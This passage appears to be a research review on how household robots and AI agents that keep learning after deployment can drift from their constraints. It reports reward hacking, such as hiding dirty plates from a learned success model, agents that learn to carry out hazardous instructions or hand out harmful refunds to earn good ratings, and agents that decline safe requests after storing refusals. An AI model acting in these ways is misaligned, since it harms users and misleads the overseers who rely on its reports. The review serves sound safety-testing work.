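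Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward unchanged. When it computes the importances, it multiplies each sample's contribution by 1/(c + 1), where c is the sample's cost. A harmless step counts in full, a speeding step counts half, and a step with the mug on its side counts 1/91. This lets the weights behind past violations change more freely, but nothing pushes them towards compliance, and the reward still favours speed. The ant earned its highest reward with this method and broke the limit about as often as with PPO+EWC.

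No algorithm achieved both a high success rate and few constraint violations on the arm. All of them also received a signal when the task changed, and the changes were abrupt. Changes in a household are more gradual and come without a signal, which makes it harder to determine when a method like EWC should save its weights.

### Harmful examples in a narrow training set

Training a model on bad examples can affect its behaviour well outside the task they came from. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma3-4B, a model that answers questions about pictures, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it 250 unrelated questions about everyday images. A second model scored the worst of three answers to each question from 0 (harmless) to 100. The average score was 1.4 before the training and 70.7 after.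 The study didn't involve a robot, but vision-language-action models are usually built on models of this kind.

The score still reached 39.1 when only 10% of the examples in the mixture were harmful. This figure needs confirmation, because the paper reports the same score and margin of error for a very different run, in which all the examples were harmful but training could adjust fewer values. Attempts at repair only partly worked. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from another subject lowered the score from 70.7 to 40.8, and adjusting the network's internal signals while it answered lowered it to 50.4 at best.

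The kitchen robot's training data would be much milder, perhaps a few successful attempts in which it happened to open a bag. Gulati and Raval also had no comparison model trained only on harmless examples, and they tested only one round of training. Their results therefore do not show that ordinary household learning erodes constraints, but they are a reason to recheck every constraint after an update, including those that seem unrelated to the new task.

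In the training run with the fewest adjustable values, the model scored 1.2 on written questions, no worse than before training, but a much worse 39.1 on questions with pictures. An inspector who tests a robot's rules only with written questions could therefore miss a change that appears when the robot is using its camera.

### Large pretrained models forget less

Coursey and colleagues trained their simulated robots from scratch. A household robot would more likely start from a vision-language-action model already trained on a huge amount of data, and there is good evidence that such models can retain earlier skills.

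In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained such models by reinforcement learning on one simulated manipulation task after another, with no protection against forgetting. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. Across three groups of tasks, success on earlier tasks fell by at most 1 percentage point, and in one group it rose by 2.4 points. The models also kept, and often improved, their success on tasks they had never trained on. Forgetting stayed low in a sequence of 30 tasks. EWC did not help, and in one group it lowered final success from 81.2% to 66.1% without reducing forgetting.

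Forgetting rose when Hu and colleagues changed any of the three ingredients. It went from 0.3 points to 78.7 when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training on demonstrations, to 40.9 without LoRA, and to 11.4 with a much smaller network. They attribute the first result to the source of the data. Supervised training pushes the network towards whatever the demonstrator did, even if the robot was unlikely to do it. The kind of reinforcement learning they used trains on the robot's own attempts, so it shifts probability among actions the robot already takes and changes its old behaviour only gradually. In a large network, most directions in which a new task pushes the weights barely affect old tasks. LoRA prevents any single layer from changing drastically.

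*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) examines supervised training, also in simulation. With a fifth of the old data replayed, one pretrained model lost about 3 points on earlier tasks and another lost nothing, while three smaller models without pretraining lost 13 to 25. Without replay, the pretrained models lost 70 and 75 points on one group of tasks, and EWC hardly changed that. One of the pretrained models regained its lost skills in roughly 6% to 11% of the original training steps, which suggests much of the knowledge was still in the network. By the same reasoning, unwanted behavior that training seems to have removed might return just as quickly.

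Results from physical robots are consistent with this. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a pretrained model ten tasks on a pair of real arms, from stacking objects to folding clothes. They scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with partial credit. After supervised training on five single-arm tasks in turn, the average score was 31.4, compared with 86.9 for models that each learned one task. When training also replayed demonstrations from earlier tasks, the average was 97.2. The pattern was almost the same for five two-arm tasks. Replaying 2% of the old demonstrations was enough to prevent forgetting on average, if training used them often enough.

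Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated studies exaggerate how well these models remember. The simulated tasks resemble one another, some may already have been in the pretraining data, and some studies scale the robot's movements with statistics that include future tasks. These criticisms are fair, but the experiment on real arms does not refute Hu and colleagues, because it used supervised training, and the simulated models also forgot badly when trained that way. It remains to be shown whether reinforcement learning protects old skills as well on a physical robot as it does in simulation. Wang and colleagues trained 16 AgiBot robots with reinforcement learning, which shows that the method is practical on real machines, but they rewarded the robots only for success.

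These three studies of forgetting measured task success or task scores, not whether a robot kept a constraint. Their results still count against the idea that further training inevitably erases constraints, because leaving a bag closed is also a learned behaviour and may benefit from the same protection. However, that protection has two gaps.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a violation the robot already commits occasionally. The kitchen robot sometimes opens a bag even at delivery, so further training can make this a habit without the robot forgetting anything.

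The other gap is that the replayed data may contain no examples of a constraint. In the experiment on real arms, replaying 2% of 500 demonstrations meant replaying ten per task. If a bag appears in one demonstration out of 50, ten chosen at random have an 82% chance of containing no bag. They might preserve the skill of clearing a worktop but not the rule about bags. A maker who relies on replay should therefore pick out episodes in which each constraint came into play and keep them in the replayed data.

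### When the reward is itself a learned model

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and people cannot watch a whole fleet of robots all day. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) has the robot's own model supply the reward. The model learns to estimate d(o, g), the number of steps left until the robot reaches goal g, given what it currently observes, o. The reward for an action is the drop in that estimate:

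rₜ = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g)

If there is no independent signal of success, as in the paper's experiments on physical robots, a separate copy of the same model also determines when an attempt has succeeded. This copy is frozen before reinforcement learning begins, while the policy keeps changing.

Summing these rewards over an attempt without discounting cancels every estimate except the first and last, leaving d(start) − d(end). If the kitchen robot starts an estimated 40 steps from a clear worktop and finishes at zero, it earns 40 however it got there. A learned reward can therefore be as insensitive to a constraint as a simple reward for success.

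The model can also be wrong about the task. Suppose the robot pushes the dirty plates behind the bread bin, where the camera cannot see them, and the model estimates that two steps remain. The robot then earns a reward of 38 for hiding the plates. An ordinary sensor error would affect only occasional attempts, but reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent, so over time the robot tends to discover such errors and exploit them more often.

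A scoring model that kept learning could come to record mistakes as successes, like the object recogniser that came to label letters as rubbish. Freezing the model prevents this, but its estimates may then become less reliable as the robot's behaviour moves away from the examples the model learned from. In both cases, people need to label a sample of attempts themselves, because success rates calculated by the model that supplies the reward will contain that model's mistakes. Before training starts, the maker can also run the scoring model on recordings of attempts that break each constraint. If those attempts score as well as ones that respect the constraint, it needs a separate penalty.

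## Testing what stored experience does when the weights are frozen

A maker can prevent the forgetting that comes with further training by freezing the robot's weights at delivery and letting it learn only through an experience memory. But the robot's behaviour can still drift because of what it stores.

### How a stored lesson changes the next action

After the robot attempts a task, a language model condenses the record of the attempt and any feedback into a short lesson, which the system stores in memory. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves the most relevant lessons and gives them to the network with the instruction.

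The policy then has the form π_θ(A | o, g, m), where m is the set of retrieved entries and the other symbols are as before. Freezing θ fixes how the network responds to each combination of o, g and m, but m keeps changing. Suppose the kitchen robot opens a bag in 1% of tasks when m is empty, and in 30% when m contains the lesson "emptying the bag made clearing up faster". Both rates were already fixed at delivery, but the second had no effect until the robot stored the lesson. Each time the robot then opens a bag and finishes quickly, it may store another similar lesson.

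### Harmless chores and harmful instructions

The most direct evidence comes from *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven language models that plan tasks in a simulated household, with no physical robot. Each agent built its memory from 269 harmless chores, then received 269 hazardous instructions, with risks such as fire, electric shock or breakage. The score is the share of hazardous instructions that the agent carried out. GPT-4o, one of the tested models, judged the results, and Zhao and colleagues report that its judgements agree closely with those of people.

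The tests used two memory systems. Agent Workflow Memory distils all its entries in advance and then stays fixed, while ReasoningBank adds entries as the agent works. With both systems, the agent retrieved three entries at each step. The table gives the percentage of harmful instructions carried out by the five models tested in every condition.

| Model | No memory | Memory built beforehand | Memory built while working | Equally long prompt, no memory |
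|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 29.0 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3 | 28.6 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

The remaining two models also got worse with a memory built beforehand. Qwen3-32B went from 20.1% to 27.9%, and Qwen3-14B went from 20.4% to 29.0%. GPT-4o's increase is about 21 more instructions out of 269. Qwen3-235B's is about nine, which could be chance by itself, but seven models are unlikely to all move in the same direction by chance.

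Zhao and colleagues tested the growing memory every 20 steps. The rate rose sharply early on and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. One possible reason for the plateau is that the agent retrieves three entries however many it has stored, so a larger memory doesn't give the network more lessons at once. In a longer run of more than 800 steps on web tasks, Qwen3-32B went from about 52% to just over 55% on a different safety test, a small change with no sign of recovery.

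The last column of the table tests whether the extra text alone weakened the models' caution, since language models often do worse with longer prompts. Zhao and colleagues removed the retrieved lessons and lengthened the standing instructions by the same average amount. The rates stayed close to those without memory, and for two models they fell slightly below. The content of the lessons therefore matters, but the control does not show which part of it is responsible, because the added text restated the instructions and contained no advice from past tasks. Neutral notes about the same rooms and objects would have made a stricter comparison.

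Retrieving more entries made the agents less safe. In the household setting, agents running on Qwen3-14B consistently carried out more harmful instructions when they retrieved seven or nine entries than when they retrieved one or three, even though every entry came from a harmless chore.

### Lessons about acting, with none about refraining

Three annotators examined cases in which an agent behaved safely without memory and unsafely with it. For GPT-4o in the household, they attributed 52.9% of these cases to lessons about actions that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. In one example, the agent had advice in memory to find and switch on key components, such as lighting, when it received an instruction that created a fire hazard. The annotators attributed another 20.6% to general procedures, such as breaking a task into steps. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the memory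 mainly reinforces carrying tasks out. Harmless chores give the agent many examples of completing tasks but no reason to refuse any.

In the other 26.5% of cases, the agent without memory had failed to produce a plan in the right format, and the retrieved lessons fixed the format. The agent had been safe only because it could not produce a usable plan, so the violation rate rose without any loss of restraint. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, these cases made up 38.9% of the total. An inspector who counts only violations would mistake them for drift, and could avoid this by recording refusals separately from failed attempts.

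The household prompts printed in the paper ask for a plan and contain no rule about dangerous tasks. The agents' caution came from their original training, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably agents would follow an explicit prohibition such as "do not open bags" when stored lessons conflict with it.

### What happens when the agent also stores refusals

A robot in a home will sometimes receive requests it should refuse, and its memory will record how it responded. To study this, Zhao and colleagues had agents learn from 50 harmful tasks as well as the harmless ones, and controlled what the agents stored in memory. Some stored only the harmful tasks they had carried out, some stored only refusals, and some stored both.

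Memories of carrying out harmful tasks made later behaviour worse. Harm fell when agents stored memories of refusals, and in the household tests the agents that stored only refusals carried out the fewest harmful instructions with each of the three models. But these agents also completed fewer harmless chores, because they began to decline safe requests. Agents with a mixed memory fell in between on both measures.

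The kitchen robot could have the same problem. If it stores "I left the bag closed" after several evenings, it may refuse to open the bread bag when someone asks for toast. It could also store whose bag it was and which rule applied, though Zhao and colleagues did not test whether such detail helps. Any test of a robot's memory should therefore pair each forbidden action with a similar one that is permitted.

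### Shortcuts learned from good ratings

The household agents drew on stored experience of whole tasks. Feedback from users can also mislead an agent, as Shao, Ren and colleagues found in agents without bodies (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025). They call harmful change through an agent's own learning "misevolution" and examine it in a model's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

In one experiment on memory, a coding agent distilled strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. Its refusal rate on harmful coding requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests, so the fall in refusals overstates the immediate harm, but it shows how far the agent's restraint had weakened better than the success rate does.

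Another experiment used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote each agent's past experiences by hand, including the ratings it had received, and then gave it a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose an action that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the business. They never did so without the memories. Because the researchers wrote a tempting shortcut into the memories, these figures show how readily the models follow one, but are little evidence of how often an agent would acquire one in normal use.

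Shao and colleagues also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. It stayed safe on their test questions until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings. There were only ten test questions, so the timing is approximate. The collapse still suggests that one unusual episode can change behaviour more than dozens of routine ones, and that a maker should retest after unusual feedback as well as on a schedule. If such an agent started to offer refunds in many kinds of conversations, including to customers who had not asked, giving refunds would have become an emergent objective.

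When the prompt told the coding agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss. In the cases with handwritten memories, the average rate of harmful choices also fell, from 71.8% to 51.4%.

### Tracing a failure to what the agent stored

Comparing failure rates before and after learning doesn't show whether a particular failure came from the learning or would have happened anyway. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using pairs of agents, one that may modify itself and one that may not. The agents are disembodied personal assistants that handle a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each of the 48 sequences has five tasks an agent can learn from, followed by five safety tests with learning switched off. Depending on the sequence, the self-modifying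 agent can change its standing instructions, its procedures for managing memory, or its tools and skills.

The agents that modified themselves completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged agents. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged agents failed none. This difference in safety is largely due to the method. An automated search rewrote each task up to five times, looking for versions in which the learning agent failed and the unchanged agent stayed safe. The result proves that such failures exist and can be found, but it doesn't show how common they are.

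The comparison is fairer across all the versions that the search tried. In 3,435 attempts each, the learning agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%) and the unchanged agents 833 times (24.3%). Only the learning agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged one failed in 242. Learning therefore made failure more likely overall, though it also prevented some failures. These versions also came from a search for failures, so neither percentage applies to everyday use.

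A language model scored each failure in the final set from 1 to 5 for how clearly it resulted from something the agent had changed about itself, and Das and colleagues counted only failures that scored 4 or more. They acknowledge that comparing their paired agents links a failure only to self-modification as a whole. To attribute a failure to one change, an investigator would need a second agent that differs only in that change. This is relatively easy when the memory consists of separate entries, because the investigator can delete the suspect lesson, keep everything else and repeat the task several times.

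Changes to memory procedures led to failures in 89 of 240 tests, or 37.1%. The rate ranged from 15 of 80 for Grok 4.3 to 56 of 80 for Kimi K2.5. Typically, an update dropped the information about when or where a lesson applied. One agent wrote a rule that priorities for a combined work and fitness calendar should apply to any source, and later carried its user's personal finance categories into a work project's expense records. A kitchen robot could make the same mistake by turning "the family let me empty this grocery bag on Saturday" into "empty grocery bags".

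Standing instructions led to failures in 38.8% of tests, often because a new rule containing words like "always" took priority over an earlier safety rule. This suggests that a prohibition in the prompt is not enough if the agent can add its own rules. Tools and skills had the highest failure rate, 55.8%, which matters for robots that save new skills as reusable programs.

### Robots that learn through memory

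Robot developers have good reason to use memory because it can improve performance quickly. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote its own notes for controlling a robot, apparently in simulation. The notes included positions it had worked out from its commands and readings of the robot's posture. With these notes, it inserted a peg in nine of ten scenes, up from one.

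*From VLM Planners to Robotic Agents* (2026) describes an agent that directs a frozen vision-language-action model and revises its own guidance after simulated trials. Its success rate over 16 tasks rose from 44.4% to 51.4%. The revisions included changes to how the agent judges whether a task is complete, so it could come to count mistakes as successes, just as a scoring model that keeps learning could.

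Skylark Labs, a company working with researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, has developed the most elaborate of these designs. In *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, each competence capsule contains a recorded movement and a set of three-dimensional reference points on the object involved. When the robot meets a similar object elsewhere, it looks for the transformation T that minimises

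D(T·P, P′) + λΩ(T)

Here P is the stored points, P′ the points in the current scene, and D the mismatch between them. Ω is a penalty for complicated transformations, and λ sets its weight. The robot then applies T to the recorded movement.

Before each movement, the system checks the planned path for collisions, reach, joint limits and contact. Afterwards, it uses sensor readings such as force and stability to determine whether the movement succeeded, and only a success can produce a new capsule. The system derives both checks from the original demonstration, and each new capsule inherits them from the one it came from. The checks guard against clumsy or physically impossible movements. However, if nothing in the demonstration reflected the rule about bags, a robot that opened a bag neatly could pass both checks and store the movement. The developers do not report how often the checks are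 wrong.

Skylark Labs claims that storing new cases raised action success from 74.0% to 87.9% in a study of five types of machine, including a robot arm, a humanoid and an off-road vehicle. In a simulated sequence of tasks, performance on earlier skills fell by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for LoRA. These are the developer's results, partly on its own data, and they measure skill, not whether a robot would keep to a household's prohibitions.

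The design limits new capsules to variations on skills the robot already has, and keeps them as separate records that someone can inspect or remove. Small extensions could still add up. A robot that learned to move a cup might succeed with a flask, store that as a new skill, and build on it to move a vase that its makers never meant it to touch.

*Zeva* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, keeps its memories for a much shorter time. It stores what the robot did and how the scene changed as a result, in a numerical form that a frozen policy can use on its next attempt. One memory covers the current attempt, and another carries over between attempts at the same task from the same starting arrangement. The system clears both before the next episode.

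In a simulated kitchen, the share of tasks completed rose from 26% to 73% over repeated attempts. A task counts as completed once any attempt succeeds, so repetition would raise the share even without learning. If every attempt had an independent 26% chance of success, the share would reach 70% after four attempts (1 − 0.74⁴). Repetition would help less if some tasks were much harder than others, but the rise is still weak evidence of learning.

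Tests on a physical two-armed robot provide a better comparison, because every version could make the same number of attempts. Across five laboratory tasks, including pouring water and preparing a salt solution, success averaged 78% with both memories and 65% without the one that persists between attempts. Chen and colleagues measured task success and the stages completed, but did not test whether the robot obeyed any constraint. Because the memory was cleared, a bad lesson also could not have built up over weeks. A later version that kept its memories would lose that protection, and the researchers already see a use for sharing memories between tasks. When they replaced a task's own memories with the closest match from another task, success at picking up a test tube fell only from 100% to 95%, and success at pouring water did not change.

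The maker of a physical robot like the kitchen one could use the same method as for the simulated household. The maker would run the same checkpoint with the memory it had at delivery, with its current memory, and with an equal amount of neutral material. The tasks should include closed bags that the robot must leave alone and containers that it is supposed to open. Since the weights are frozen, the maker can do part of this testing before delivery by writing lessons that the robot might learn in a home, inserting them into the memory, and seeing which of them lead it to break a rule.

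## Tracing the interests a robot forms for itself

Training and stored lessons change how a robot carries out the tasks people give it, but an open-ended learner also practises things nobody assigned. Its designers build in a signal that makes some activities more attractive than others, and the interests it forms depend on what it finds in a particular home. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a simulated world, points out that even the most open-ended learning methods rely on such a signal.

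### Novelty, surprise and competence

*Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) sorts these signals into three families. A novelty signal compares what the robot perceives with its memory of what it has perceived before, so a new toaster would attract the kitchen robot. A surprise signal comes from a predictor, which forecasts what the robot will sense next, and is high when the forecast is wrong. A drawer that sticks when it should slide would therefore attract the robot. A competence signal requires a goal, such as an open drawer, and measures how well the robot achieves it.

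Each family has one version that uses the current level, such as the size of the prediction error, and another that uses the change in that level over time. A robot that seeks large errors and a robot that seeks falling errors can develop very different interests in the same kitchen.

Intrinsic motivations also change over time differently from ordinary needs. The need to recharge goes away when the battery is full and returns when it runs down, but an interest tends to disappear for good once the robot has learned what there was to learn, unless it forgets. What the robot learned may only become useful much later, or never.

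### How learning progress divides the robot's time

Learning progress is the version based on falling errors. Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004), in *The Playground Experiment*, define it in a way that amounts to:

LP(t) = Ē(t − τ) − Ē(t)

Here Ē(t) is the average squared prediction error over recent attempts at an activity, and Ē(t − τ) is the same average τ attempts earlier. LP is positive when errors are falling and negative when they are rising.

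Suppose the kitchen robot can spend its spare time trying cupboard latches, handling dishes or watching a television whose picture it cannot predict. The table uses invented prediction errors to show how the robot would divide its time in proportion to either its progress or its current error.

| Activity | Earlier error | Current error | Progress | Time, by progress | Time, by current error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
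| Cupboard latches | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 95% | 25% |
| Dishes | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5% | 8% |
| Television | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0% | 67% |

A robot that follows progress spends nearly all its spare time on latches, which nobody mentioned to it. It spends very little on dishes, its assigned task, because it is already good at them. If its error on dishes settles at 0.09, its progress drops to zero and it stops practising them. Once its error on latches settles too, the robot will move on to something else, perhaps the zips on the family's bags.

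The robot may still clear the kitchen after meals, because its mission gives it a separate reason to. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007), Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner suggest adding learning progress to other rewards in a weighted sum. With equal weights, the robot would choose latches over a chore worth 0.1 per step while its progress on latches was 0.20, and switch to the chore once that progress fell below 0.1. The family would see the robot neglect the dishes for a while and then return to them.

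Learning progress can also be slow to respond when a skill decays. The robot updates its error record for an activity only when it does that activity, so if it gets worse at handling dishes while it practises on latches, the record still shows 0.09. When it returns to dishes and its errors rise, progress becomes negative, which steers it away just when practice would help. The 2007 design reduces this risk by giving each kind of situation its own predictor, so learning about latches does not overwrite what the robot has learned about dishes.

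Unlike the example, that design typically chooses at random 35% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected progress. If the random choices fell evenly on the three activities, latches would get 77% of the time, and dishes and the television about 12% each. A log that shows the robot at the television for an eighth of its spare time is therefore no evidence of an interest in television. An inspector has to know the rate of random choices to interpret such a log.

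### Attraction to noise

A robot that seeks large prediction errors would spend most of its time at the television, because its errors there never fall. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example of a set showing only static, which would hold such a robot's attention for hours. Their 2007 paper has a more dangerous example, a robot that repeatedly runs into a wall at speed because it cannot predict how it will bounce. In a kitchen, such a robot might keep dropping glasses, since nobody can predict where the pieces will land.

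Rewarding falling errors still doesn't solve the problem if the robot compares its errors across all its recent activity. The robot could face the static and repeatedly close its eyes. Each time, the picture would turn black and the error would fall, which would count as progress. To avoid this, the robot should compare each situation only with similar ones. In Oudeyer and colleagues' system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, the robot sorts its experience into regions, each with its own predictor and error record. When a region holds too many examples, the robot splits it in two, choosing the split that best groups examples with similar outcomes.

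The first test used a simulated two-wheeled robot that could make sounds of different pitch. One range of sounds made a toy jump to the robot, another made the toy stop, and a third made it move at random. The robot had to predict how far away the toy would be. After about 250 random actions, it concentrated on the sounds that brought the toy to it, which were easy to learn. It then shifted to the sounds that stopped the toy, where the distance depended on how the robot drove. It largely ignored the sounds that made the toy move at random, which it could not learn to predict. Over 100 repetitions, it learned to predict the effect of the sounds that stopped the toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

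*Curiously Adaptive Growing Intelligent Neural Gas*, a student project, adds some evidence from a physical robot dog. The dog faced a monitor with three moving circles. It watched the ones whose paths it could predict and ignored those it could not learn, though the method still had trouble with real sensor data.

Baldassarre notes that learning progress is a noisy signal and slow to adjust, because the robot needs many attempts to tell a real fall in error from chance. He also describes a method that predicts only the image features that the robot's own actions affect. A robot using this method would ignore the television, at least until it learned to use the remote control.

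Prediction may also be the wrong thing to measure when the aim is to learn a skill. The kitchen robot could learn to predict that a wine glass will slip long before it learns to hold one. Its prediction error would then stop falling, and it would lose interest before it had learned to hold the glass. Baldassarre therefore considers progress in competence a better guide to which skill to practise.

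### A robot dog on a play mat

The best-known test of learning progress on a physical robot is the Playground Experiment. Oudeyer and colleagues put an AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony, on a baby's play mat with toys it could see, bite or hit. The robot could not walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg, or crouch and bite. It controlled these movements by choosing five numbers: two for the direction of its head, two for the strength and angle of the swing, and one for the depth of the crouch. Three sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

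The AIBO started with no information about how its movements related to its sensor readings. Most random actions had no visible effect, because the robot had to face a toy to bite it, and had to look at a toy while hitting it to detect that the toy moved. Each action took about a second, and everything on the mat came to rest before the next one began. A run lasted most of a day.

In the run that the paper describes in detail, the robot began with random actions and then went through a series of distinct phases:

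1. It stopped biting and hitting and only moved its head.
2. It bit in all directions, mostly at nothing.
3. It swung its leg without looking anywhere in particular.
4. It looked around the edges of one toy, which moved in and out of view.
5. It bit the toy that it could bite, often successfully, and came back to this a little later.
6. It hit the other toy while looking at it, and often made it swing.

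The order roughly matches the difficulty of the movements. Looking takes two numbers to specify, biting three and hitting four. Nobody had rewarded the robot for biting or hitting, so both skills came from the combination of its curiosity, its body and the toys within reach. The robot later lost interest in both, and whether such a passing interest counts as an objective is a separate question.

Several runs with the physical robot followed broadly similar patterns but differed in detail. To measure this variation, the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a model to predict their effects, and used it to simulate the experiment 200 times. The robot reached a period of regular, successful biting in every run and of successful hitting in 78%. Only 34% of runs followed the full pattern, in which the robot first just looked, then bit and hit aimlessly, and only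 later bit or hit the right toy. In one unusual run, it hit the right toy before it had concentrated on anything else. The 34% figure depends partly on how large a burst of activity had to be to count as a phase, but the runs clearly varied.

All 200 runs used the same algorithm in the same simulated surroundings, yet interests developed differently from run to run. Real homes also differ in their surroundings, so a maker that has sold the same robot to many homes can't infer one robot's interests by studying another.

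The researchers' records suggest how to follow an individual robot. They tracked what share of their robot's last 100 actions were looks, bites or hits, which toy it faced, and how often it succeeded. In the simpler simulation, they also plotted the prediction error for each region and could see why the robot changed activity. These plots are harder to use in a complex setting because, as Oudeyer and colleagues warn, the splitting rule produces many regions that people cannot easily interpret. A household robot would have no region labelled "latches", so an inspector would have to match its regions with video of what it was doing.

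### How an interest becomes a stored goal

An interest determines only what the robot spends its time on. To practise deliberately, the robot also needs a goal, a result it can try to bring about again. *Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014) defines a goal as a set of world states that an agent desires to achieve through its own actions. A sunny day does not qualify, because the robot cannot bring it about. "More reward" does not qualify either, because there is no point at which the robot has achieved it.

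They argue that goals summarise rewards, and write the reward in a form that separates the two parts of a goal:

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e(c) + e′(a)

Here c is the situation and a is the action. The function h gives the goal for the situation, and f gives the outcome of the action in the same coordinates. The closer the outcome is to the goal, the higher the reward. The last two terms cover rewards that depend only on the situation or only on the action. Rolf and Asada show that any reward function can take this form, and give a method for learning h and f from experience.

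The test used a simulated arm with three joints and an object somewhere within view. The reward depended only on how much eye-catching detail fell within the arm's field of view, and a hand and an object close together scored higher than either alone. Over five runs of a million samples each, h came to represent the position of the object and f the position of the hand. The arm then touched the object with its hand in 100% of tests, although it was never rewarded for touching anything.

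Besides the reward, the designers gave the arm the positions of the hand and the object as numbers, some random numbers to ignore, and a separate algorithm that made it practise whatever goals it found. Even so, someone watching the arm would naturally assume its designers had asked it to reach. A household robot with a similar preference for visual detail might move its hand to the most brightly patterned thing on the worktop, which could be a shopping bag or a vase.

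Other methods select goals directly from what the robot has experienced. The first two columns of this table summarise five methods that Baldassarre reviews, and the third gives invented examples.

| Method | What the robot stores as a goal | Possible result in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Bottlenecks | States it passes through in many different tasks | Standing in the doorway |
| Salient events | A sudden change, such as a light or a sound | Making a glass smash |
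| Self-caused changes | Something new that follows its own action | An open shopping bag |
| Empowerment | States from which it can reach many different outcomes | Every cupboard and bag left open |
| Imagination | New states that a model composes from familiar ones | Dirty plates in the fridge |

There is a sensible reason for each method. Doorways are useful for many journeys, and a robot that collects the changes it can cause will gradually learn to change its surroundings at will. But none of the methods takes account of whether anyone wants the result. The third must also distinguish changes the robot caused from those that happened anyway. Otherwise, a robot that touches the worktop just as somebody switches the kettle on might store "the kettle is boiling" as a change it can cause.

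A stored goal can outlast the interest that produced it. In many of the designs Baldassarre reviews, curiosity determines which goal the robot practises, but the reward during practice is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and it does not shrink as the robot improves. When the kitchen robot has mastered opening bags and moved on to practising something else, it still has the goal of an open bag and can reliably achieve it.

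The robot may then use that goal as a step towards another. *Autonomous Generation of Sub-goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots* (Fallas Hernández, Martínez Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, tested on a real robot, that generates its own sub-goals and chains them together to reach more general goals. Reusing skills saves learning time. In a home, however, the robot could start opening bags again months after it had stopped practising, as a step in putting away the groceries. An inspector therefore needs the list of stored goals as well as the log of how the robot spends its time.

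### Twelve goals from random driving

*Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance and Achievement Goal Types*, by Dhakan, Merrick and colleagues, describes experiments with a simulated e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot, whose goals came from random experience. The robot first drove at random around a walled arena while a program recorded its speed, direction and sensor readings. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar records, and the centre of each group became a goal.

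This produced 12 goals, of which five were ways of driving backwards. Another goal combined sensor readings that matched no plausible position in the arena, with a wall near the right and front-left sensors but not near the front-right sensor between them. Dhakan and colleagues suggest this happened because the clusters were too coarse or the records contained noise. A robot can therefore generate goals that are impossible as well as unwanted, and it could spend a long time on one it can never achieve.

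The robot then had ten trials of 25,000 steps for each goal, with a reward of 1 whenever it was close enough to the goal state and −1 otherwise. It learned to keep reversing at high speed, and was in that state for an average of 888 steps per trial. It almost never stopped in front of a wall, and never stopped with one behind it. In an arena 5 metres across, it was rarely near a wall at the right angle. When the researchers shrank the arena to 25 centimetres, it learned to do both. A goal can thus remain unused in a robot's store until a change in its surroundings makes the goal achievable, and someone who checked only the robot's current behaviour would miss it.

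The same stored state can also lead to different behaviour depending on the type of goal, so a list of goals is incomplete without their types. If the state is an open bag, a maintenance goal rewards keeping the bag open, an approach goal rewards getting closer to that state, and an avoidance goal rewards moving away from it. An achievement goal rewards a particular change, such as from closed to open.

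How well an avoidance goal works as a prohibition depends on how it is rewarded. The combined formula that Dhakan and colleagues give rewards the robot only if it was already outside a threshold distance and has just moved further away. Suppose a robot must keep out of the study, and the rewards are 1 and −1. If it stands still at a safe distance, it receives −1 at every step. If it keeps stepping towards the door and back again, it averages zero, so the formula favours hovering near the study over staying put. The paper also allows designers to reward the robot just for staying away, which would suit a prohibition better.

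### Whether undirected practice is worth its cost

Supporters of open-ended learning argue that nobody can list in advance everything a robot will need to know. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that a robot meant to learn for life might face thousands of tasks, and writing a reward for each would be impractical. People are also poor judges of which simpler exercises would prepare a robot for a harder task. For example, a kitchen robot that has spent its evenings practising on latches may open a newly fitted childproof cupboard catch on its first attempt.

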